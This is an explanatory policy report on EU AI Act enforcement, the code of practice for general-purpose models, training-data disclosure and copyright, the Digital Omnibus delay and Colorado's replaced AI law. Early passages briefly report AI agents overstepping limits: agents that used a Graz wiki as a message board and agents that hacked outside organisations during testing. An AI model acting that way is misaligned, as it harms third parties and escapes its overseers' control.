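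Accounts differ on how many of these requests concerned safety. AFP quotes the Commission as saying that the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying an interview by the news site Euractiv, reports more than 30 copyright requests and a separate set of security requests to selected developers of advanced models. The security requests asked how companies prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. The safety chapter covers these topics, so even a company that never signed it might have to answer questions shaped by it.

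A company can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the underlying rules (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also recall models in extreme cases.

By then the reporting duty had applied to a real incident. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission confirmed two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadlines it had agreed to, because they don't know the filing date or which category of harm applied.

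In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked into outside organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer could follow the code for its released models while the most alarming incidents fell outside the Act.

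In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and the changes each company had made since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up its information requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

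### Whether refusing to sign has made a difference

The Commission's stated policy is more lenient toward signatories, but there is much less evidence that it treats them differently in practice. The Commission has not named the companies that received the August requests, and Nemko Digital reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral had not responded to Euractiv's questions.

To explain how the Commission chose some of the recipients, its tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out developers with which it had recently been in close dialogue. This favours companies that talk to the AI Office, and signatories probably talk to it more, since the office chairs a task force for them. But a company can be in dialogue without signing, so the selection doesn't prove that the Commission singled out companies that had refused to sign.

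OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the most visible pressure, both signed, but their testing incidents explain that pressure better than their signatures do. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, but whether the Commission sent Meta similar questions is not clear from the public record. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so any comparison is also early.

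### One refusal among many signatures

Meta's refusal counts as a breakdown under the definition used here. Meta had endorsed the main ideas at Seoul, then declined to sign a code that attached deadlines, outside testers and a regulator to them. However, it had never endorsed the code itself, and Kroet notes that it had already criticised the Commission's work on these rules, so its opposition to this approach was consistent.

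The case that the wider consensus collapsed is weaker. When Euronews (2025) reported that Google would sign, Meta was the only US technology giant that had said it would refuse. Google was worried about slow approvals and trade secrets, so if the costs alone had been enough to end support, it would probably have declined to sign too. The large signatories were still on the list in September 2026, after fines had become possible, which is better evidence of their support than their original signatures.

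The companies may still have signed more because of the law behind the code than because they agreed with it. They had to comply with the Act anyway, and the code offered a more predictable way to do so. Companies that signed the White House and Seoul promises had no such incentive, and they kept those promises unevenly. On this reading, the companies remained willing to cooperate with a binding law, but it is unproven that they thought its burdens were worthwhile.

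Meta's later conduct fits that reading fairly well. On 28 July 2026 it announced that it would sign a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. According to PPC Land (2026), signatories must attach both a hidden watermark and signed metadata to AI-made images, audio and video, and offer a free tool for detecting the content. Those requirements carry concrete costs, but Meta had been working on such labels since February 2024, and marking was already the White House commitment that companies kept best. The legal duty was also five days away, with fines of up to 3% of turnover, and more than 180 organisations signed, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Meta was evidently willing to join a detailed EU code when the work was familiar and the penalty was close. When it turned down the code for general-purpose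 models in July 2025, it was not yet used to dealing with either outside testing or the fines.

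## Copyright and training-data disclosure as reasons for refusal

xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code and turned down the other two, one of which is about copyright. So perhaps some companies would accept safety duties but object to the copyright and disclosure duties that come with them. If that is common, lawmakers could win more support for safety rules by passing them separately.

### Why one law covers both

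Safety and copyright came together in the AI Act because both concern the same products. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that the Act changed drastically during its three years of drafting, as large language models arrived. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, mention both risks to public safety and the problems artists face when developers train on their work. Legislators dealt with both in the same chapter and gave one regulator the job of enforcing it.

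The copyright policy and the training summary are still legally separate from the safety duties, since they fall under Article 53 and the safety duties under Article 55. The code follows this division, and the European Commission describes the code's three chapters as separately authored. The Act, not the code, requires the training summary and has a separate template for it, so a company that refuses to sign the code still has to publish one.

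### What the copyright chapter requires

A 2019 EU directive allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to those works. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving that use. A developer then needs their permission, as the European Commission (2026) explained in a reply to the European Parliament.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter commit to:

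- write a copyright policy and make someone responsible for it
- respect paywalls when crawling the web, and skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers
- obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone, and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs
- take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and prohibit infringing uses
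- name a contact for rights holders and deal with their complaints

Most of the copyright chapter's requirements are fairly mild. A signatory must act on complaints "within a reasonable time", while the safety chapter sets deadlines in days for serious incidents. If a company also runs a search engine, the copyright chapter only encourages it to make sure that opting out of AI training doesn't hurt a website's search listing. The commitments on paywalls, pirate sites and opt-outs apply to crawling by the developer or on its behalf. If the developer downloads a dataset that someone else compiled, copyright law still applies, but the chapter adds little.

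COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the third draft's narrow focus on scraping. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, thought the drafters had toned down the chapter's ambitions considerably. The think tank Bruegel (2025) found the same draft "still unnecessarily restrictive on copyright", although it agreed that developers shouldn't train on pirated content or let their models reproduce protected works.

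Signing doesn't protect a company from copyright lawsuits, because the chapter says that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law. How far the mining exception covers AI training is also unsettled. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), a non-binding opinion by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, addresses this question in a Hungarian case between Like Company and Google. Szpunar regarded the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing indicated that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, but discussed them anyway. He concluded that training involves copying protected works, and that the exception can cover this copying without unreasonably harming rights holders.

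### What a developer must reveal about its data

The template is much more specific than the copyright chapter. The table summarises the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Part of the form | What the developer reveals | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model name, release date, languages, types of content, latest collection date, and size within one of three broad ranges | Exact size and the mix of sources |
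| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, meaning over 3% of the public data of that type | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data | The sellers and the price |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that aren't public |
| Scraped data | Crawler names and behaviour, collection dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains and the individual works |
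| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which services | The data itself |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | The outputs |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books it digitised | A list of titles |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Detailed internal practices |

Suppose a developer trains a model on 12 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Public datasets supply 4 trillion, and the rest come from a licensed newspaper archive and 2 million crawled websites. The developer ticks the "more than 10 trillion" box. It names and links to every public dataset of more than 120 billion tokens. For the newspaper archive, it only has to say that it licensed some text. It also lists the 200,000 domains that supplied the most content.

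If a blogger's site is not on that list, the blogger can't tell from the summary whether the developer used it. The Commission recommends that developers answer when asked, but they don't have to. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check for individual works.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the 10% rule does not make clear whether developers should count each type of content separately or all of it together, or how they should measure size. If they counted everything together by file size, video sites would probably push many newspapers off the list.

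### Why developers avoid disclosing it

Developers have at least three reasons to reveal as little as possible. The first is competition, since rivals can use a good list of sources to decide what to collect. The template protects some of this information by leaving out licence details and the data mix, but a domain list would still be useful to a competitor.

Lawsuits are another reason for refusal. The Commission says the summary should help rights holders enforce their rights, so a useful summary may also be evidence against the developer. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that Anthropic's summary contained no information on which domains the company had scraped. It also reports that none of the summaries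 mentioned the data sources at issue in AI training lawsuits.

Tracing training data takes work because a developer has to know where the data came from, when it was collected and how much of it remained after filtering. The European Commission accepts that this may be impossible for older models. If a developer released a model before August 2025 and can't recover some information without disproportionate effort, it may leave gaps and explain them.

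Writing a training-data summary is manageable for a developer that keeps good records. Blankvoort and colleagues scored summaries on up to 242 questions, weighted by importance. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been meant as an official summary, scored 33% and 25%. These grades partly reflect how much a developer has to hide. Bria AI got an A for usefulness, but it said it had trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little.

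The researchers found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began for new models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, with only a very brief description of its data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still working out what the rules required. The template had come out only nine days before the duty began, so some delay was understandable, but several much smaller developers had published summaries by January.

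The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after fines became possible, and 80 by early December. Part of the increase came from new models, but the timing suggests that enforcement mattered. Grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* run from A+ to F:

| Company and model | Signed the copyright chapter | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | C+ | C |
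| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | C | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | No | C | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | No | D+ | D+ |

Signing the chapter made little visible difference to the quality of the summaries. Meta and xAI published summaries about as good as those of the large signatories. The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one, all from companies that signed the code. This doesn't prove that signatories comply less, because the list is preliminary and includes no models from Alibaba or Baidu, even though the lab couldn't find summaries from either company in August.

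In August, the lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Ambiguity over how to count the top 10% might explain an odd list, but not a missing one. I think developers left out the lists more because of competition and legal risk than because of the work of compiling them. None of the large signatories publicly refused to disclose their sources, so counting public refusals underestimates how much companies resisted the rule.

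On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had sent its copyright requests to developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

### The complaint that the duties are too weak

Many supporters of disclosure think the EU gave developers too much. A novelist can't tell from the summary whether a developer trained on a particular book, and without that information it is hard to ask for payment or sue. Open Future, a think tank that promotes the digital commons, also objected to the timetable. It warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers might present new models as minor updates to old ones to keep the later deadline of August 2027.

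In a 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called existing copyright law insufficient for generative AI and asked for more transparency and fair pay for rights holders, according to the European Commission. Euronews reported in *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) that eleven EU governments wanted the Commission to propose new legislation.

A compromise is hard to find because a list of individual works would give rights holders evidence, and developers would resist it for that reason. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't usually create such a direct conflict over money.

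### What the choices of xAI and Meta show

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025. According to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety", that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. At least one large developer was therefore willing to accept detailed safety commitments while rejecting copyright ones.

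Copyright may not have been xAI's only objection. It also rejected the transparency chapter, which covers model documentation, and its complaint about innovation was not limited to copyright. We also don't know how much it agreed with the safety chapter, since the Act's safety duties applied whether or not it signed. Its refusal was not a breakdown as defined here, because the Seoul commitments it had signed covered severe risks, not training-data disclosure.

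Meta's refusal is evidence against the copyright explanation, because Meta rejected even the safety chapter, and the public reasons Shah reports did not include copyright. Meta may still have disliked the copyright chapter, or preferred to reject the whole code rather than appear to approve part of it.

Google's choice also counts against a simple version of the claim, since it signed all three chapters despite its own objection on copyright.

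### California's training-data law

California offers a useful comparison because it regulates training data in a separate law from frontier safety. Assembly Bill 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their datasets. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of what it must cover:

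- where the data came from
- when the developer collected it and whether collection continues
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information

The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI sued the state three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The company argued that the law violated its free-speech rights, took valuable property without compensation and was too vague.

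In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" made it difficult to find that the company was likely to win. He did not rule out that training data can be a trade secret. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

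The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports California. It argues in its brief, described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state called transparency "an important governmental interest".

Instead of suing, OpenAI and Anthropic published broad descriptions that left out details about specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). If California accepts such descriptions, complying may cost a developer very little. xAI's lawsuit is good evidence that xAI objects to training-data disclosure even when no safety duties come with it, but it is little evidence of whether other companies do.

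### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill

In the UK, the main dispute was between the two houses of Parliament. In late 2024 the government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless rights holders opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). The government had also named greater transparency about training data as one of its aims.

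In 2025, Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led efforts in the House of Lords to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that AI developers would have to disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement several times, and the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove them. Ministers argued that they should first finish considering AI and copyright as a whole. The bill became law in June without the requirement.

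The Act instead required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report before 18 March 2026, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence*. The department gave Parliament a progress statement in December 2025, and the government published both documents on 18 March. Afterwards, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) still described the government's approach as "wait and see".

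The government nominally supported transparency but postponed action, declining to impose a specific duty when peers proposed one. The bill didn't require developers to test for catastrophic risks, so such a requirement can't have caused the resistance. The government did have a reason to wait, since a disclosure rule depends partly on what copyright law allows. But supporters of the Lords' proposal could reply that rights holders need to know what developers have used, whichever rule the government eventually chooses.

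### Whether separate rules would have won more support

The best argument for keeping training-data disclosure out of safety laws is that it creates opponents a safety law doesn't need. A developer can believe that models need careful testing and still not want to help people sue it. Separate laws also limit the damage if one fails. xAI's lawsuit in California targets only the data law, so a victory wouldn't remove the state's requirement that frontier developers publish and follow safety frameworks.

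However, the EU code already gave companies most of the benefits of separating safety from copyright. They could sign the safety chapter alone, and xAI was the only large developer that did. Splitting the code into separate documents would probably not have changed Meta's answer. The AI Act could also have lost supporters if its copyright rules had been separated out, because some people cared about it mainly for those rules. For example, the French culture ministry set up a task force on the disclosure duty and had it propose a template for France to put forward in Europe, as described in a report by the ministry's advisory council on copyright, CSPLA (2024). It is hard to know how many votes such interests brought to the Act, or whether a separate safety law would have passed without them.

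Copyright and safety also overlap in the template, which requires developers to describe how they remove illegal material from training data, including child sexual abuse images and terrorist content. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no such measures. If lawmakers moved the whole template into a copyright law, they would need another way to get that information.

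Separating copyright and training-data disclosure from safety would probably have won few additional signatures for the EU's safety chapter. The case for separation is stronger where legislators have to accept or reject a whole bill, since they can't opt out of one chapter as xAI did.

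## Postponing the rules for high-risk AI in the EU and Colorado

The biggest change to the AI Act so far postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the EU's governments approved it that May. In the same month, Colorado enacted a law on many of the same uses of AI, such as hiring. By the end of July 2026, the EU had delayed its main deadlines by 12 to 16 months, and Colorado had repealed most of its law before it applied.

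### Why late standards matter

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that develops it, must formally check that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. The requirements cover record-keeping, data checks, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security, and many of them are general. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but a company selling CV-sorting software can't work out from that phrase how many older applicants its data should include.

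Harmonised standards are meant to fill in these details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider following them complies with the law. A provider can ignore the standards, but it then has to show that its own method is good enough and may lose the option of assessing itself. A company that sells face-recognition software, for instance, needs an outside assessor if it hasn't applied the standards.

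The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the first high-risk rules were due to start. Many governments had also failed to name their national authorities by August 2025. This threatened to delay the approval of outside assessors, whom some companies needed before they could sell their products.

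The Commission was behind as well. In November 2025 it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and how providers should meet the requirements.

### From a conditional delay to fixed dates

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed that the high-risk rules start only after the Commission had decided that enough support, such as standards or guidelines, was available. Companies would then have six months to comply for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and 12 months for AI built into regulated products. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

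The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept those two dates but removed the condition, so the rules start then whether or not the standards are ready. The longest possible delay stayed the same, but the rules can no longer start sooner. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 2 December 2026, the rules for hiring software would have applied from 2 June 2027 under its proposal, six months earlier than they now will.

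Companies can plan for fixed dates, whereas the proposal might have given them only six months' notice. The proposal also gave companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly, since late standards would have delayed the rules. With fixed dates, late standards only leave companies less time to prepare. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same problem in 2027. The law's only deadline for the Commission to have support ready is "in due time".

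The governments settled their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The two sides had hoped to agree in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over product safety laws held them up until May. Parliament's support also changed during the process:

| Date | What Parliament voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
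|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | The AI Act | 523 | 46 | 49 |
| March 2026 | Its own version of the omnibus | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June 2026 | The deal with governments, in committee | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June 2026 | The deal with governments, in plenary | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The March 2026 result comes from the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and the committee result from Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the final count, with 65% of those voting in favour.

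The 174 abstentions don't point to a single objection. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise, while French liberals and Socialists largely abstained. Voters had also elected a new Parliament in June 2024, so although the institution changed its position, many of the members who postponed the rules had never voted for the Act.

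The governments approved the omnibus on 29 June. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the original deadline for the listed uses. Companies that had waited for the delay therefore took a risk until almost the last week, and those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

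### What the omnibus relaxed

Parliament and the governments rejected or softened several of the Commission's proposed relaxations:

| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | When support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | When support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
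| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it but needn't guarantee any level |
| Systems in high-risk areas that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Provider registers them | No registration | Provider registers them with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

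They went further than the Commission on AI in products. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. They also took machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, it must identify duties that existing safety laws cover equally well, so that companies don't have to do the same work twice.

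Mid-sized companies got the simpler documentation that the Commission had proposed for them, as well as lower maximum fines.

The delay will also exempt some systems permanently. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The omnibus kept this exemption and moved its cutoff date. It also clarifies that one unit sold before the cutoff exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the requirements.

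The exemption's effect depends on what authorities treat as a significant change. Developers update most software often, so many products may lose the exemption fairly soon. But a company close to finishing a product now has a reason to release it before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning it.

### What it added and what it left alone

The omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on these "nudification" tools to the scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the law entered into force.

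The ban covers tools designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Providers may have to clean their training data, train models to refuse, filter outputs and respond to reports of misuse. Legislators imposed these costs, with a short deadline, in the same law that postponed other duties because compliance was difficult. They accepted vague terms in the ban, such as "reasonable and adequate", without waiting for standards. The harm was already visible, and few companies would want to defend a right to produce such material.

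The AI Office also gained the power to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can now impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate. This moves supervision of large technology companies from national authorities to a single regulator that was already hiring specialists.

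The omnibus barely changed the duties for general-purpose models or their dates, although it removed the Commission's unused power to make the code of practice generally valid across the EU. It also left the main requirements for high-risk systems largely unchanged, so most providers will eventually have to do what the 2024 Act required.

The model rules may have been easier to keep on schedule for at least two reasons. Their code of practice was late but ready, while the standards for high-risk systems didn't exist. The model rules also place their heaviest duties on perhaps 5 to 15 developers, whereas the Commission's assumptions imply about 7,400 providers of high-risk systems. Many more companies, spread across all member states, therefore had a reason to ask their governments for relief from the high-risk rules.

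### What the rules would cost

All the cost figures are forecasts, because the high-risk rules have never applied. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it put the maximum cost at around 10,000 euros for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros to verify certain systems. For the whole EU, it estimated 100 to 500 million euros a year, plus about 100 million for verification.

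That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published much higher figures. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years, and that a small firm with a high-risk system could pay up to 400,000 euros. Almost all of that was for setting up and running a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it develops and checks its products. The Commission had assumed in its own estimate that companies already had such procedures. CEPS, a research institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the Center had reached the 31 billion figure by applying costs meant for high-risk systems far too widely.

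The two estimates partly describe different firms. A medical device maker already has a quality management system, so it might pay close to the Commission's figure, while a start-up without one could pay much more.

In 2025 the Commission also estimated how much its omnibus proposal would save each year:

| Proposed change | Claimed annual saving (million euros) |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222.75 |
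| Delaying the high-risk rules | 68 to 204 |
| Supervising more systems centrally | 3.7 |
| Simpler documents for mid-sized companies | 2.5 |
| Ending registration of exempt systems | 0.15 |
| Total | 297.2 to 433.2 |

More than half of the total comes from the first line, even at the high end. The Commission multiplied 1,000 euros by about 222,750 companies that use AI, and the 1,000 euros was largely a judgement. Parliament and the governments then kept a weaker version of that duty, so the final law will probably save less than the proposal would have.

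The saving from the delay depends on how much more companies would pay if they had to comply without standards. The Commission assumed 34% more and applied that to its 2021 estimate:

34% × (100 to 500 million + 100 million) = 68 to 204 million euros

The 34% figure comes from a survey of AI Pact companies, which had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. The survey had 44 responses, but the published percentages are only possible if 15 or 30 companies answered this question. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by more than 80%, others chose lower ranges, and 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them it would be about 57%, so the Commission may have underestimated the extra cost. But the evidence is a small number of guesses from companies that could benefit from a delay. The saving would also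 last only until the standards are ready, so it isn't really annual.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates for the Commission's digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided". The estimates for the AI Act are one-sided because the Commission put no value on the benefits for fundamental rights that a delay could postpone, although it acknowledged this effect and judged it proportionate. The estimates therefore omit, for example, the harm to someone whom a biased system rejects for a job in early 2027.

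The Commission did no full impact assessment, saying that its changes were technical and that it had no options it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept for the delay, because the Commission could have compared keeping the original date, tying the date to the standards, and fixing a later date. Parliament and the governments chose a fixed later date over the Commission's own proposal.

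### Late standards or deregulation

Supporters of the delay argue that it makes little sense to enforce rules before companies can find out what the rules require. Applying the rules in August 2026 would have favoured large companies that can pay lawyers to interpret the Act, and national authorities might have interpreted it differently. In a public consultation, 62 companies that develop AI, or 77.5% of those answering, named the lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle.

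Consumer groups and other nonprofits replied that work on the rules shouldn't slow down, because delay discourages companies from investing in compliance. Some standards bodies agreed. The standards are also voluntary. The EU could have kept the date while promising leniency at first, as it did for general-purpose models. That would have given providers a reason to begin work that doesn't depend on standards, such as keeping records and assigning people to oversee a system.

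Late standards are a good reason for the omnibus to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, but they don't explain why it also narrows the definition of a safety component and weakens the duty on staff knowledge. For those changes, the Commission and the legislators mainly cited legal clarity and the burden on smaller firms. The Commission openly presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised up to 5 billion euros in savings by 2029 from the measures as a whole. In October 2025, national leaders had also called for "ambitious simplification packages", including on digital rules. Deregulation was therefore at least part of the aim, although the Commission said it would not lower the level of protection.

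The role of outside pressure is harder to establish. The omnibus fits the wishes of European industry better than those of the US, especially in its changes for machinery and mid-sized companies. European chief executives had asked for a two-year delay and got up to 16 months for high-risk systems. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US technology companies. But if US pressure had been the main cause, the Commission would probably have proposed relief from the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on US developers. Instead, it left those duties in place and sought more power over large platforms.

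### Colorado's reservations from the start

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in important decisions, including those about jobs, health care, education and housing. Companies that developed or used such systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by an AI system. They also needed risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. People had a right to be told about the system, to correct wrong data and to appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that many people feared private lawsuits would follow anyway.

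Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before its February 2026 effective date, so his later push for changes was consistent with his original position. The legislature, however, removed specific duties that it had itself passed.

Legislators couldn't agree on how to amend the law in the regular session of 2025. Polis called a special session that August, partly to consider changes to it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), several competing bills failed, and at the last minute the legislature agreed only to move the law's effective date to 30 June 2026. The duties stayed the same. Both sides could accept a delay because it kept the law in place while giving opponents another session to change it.

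In October 2025 Polis set up a working group that included lawmakers and the attorney general's office. The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to start. The 2024 law will never take effect, and the new one applies from 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains.

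### What Colorado removed

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must still disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Under the old law, a landlord who used software to screen tenants would generally have had to assess every year whether the software discriminated, and take reasonable care to prevent it. Under the new one, the landlord mainly has to tell applicants about the software and keep records. Other laws still prohibit housing discrimination, but a rejected applicant or the state would have to discover it without an assessment to help them. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*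 (2026) that the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. That prediction was never tested, because the 2024 law never applied. Its replacement had broad support from both parties, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported. State senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement, which suggests that some of the original backers preferred a weaker law to another year of dispute, or to no law at all.

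Colorado also faced federal pressure. The US Justice Department and xAI joined a lawsuit against the 2024 law, and a federal court suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). The suspension may have made the replacement easier to pass, but it can't explain the replacement's contents, because the working group had published its proposal the month before. Polis had also set up the group before Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI rules.

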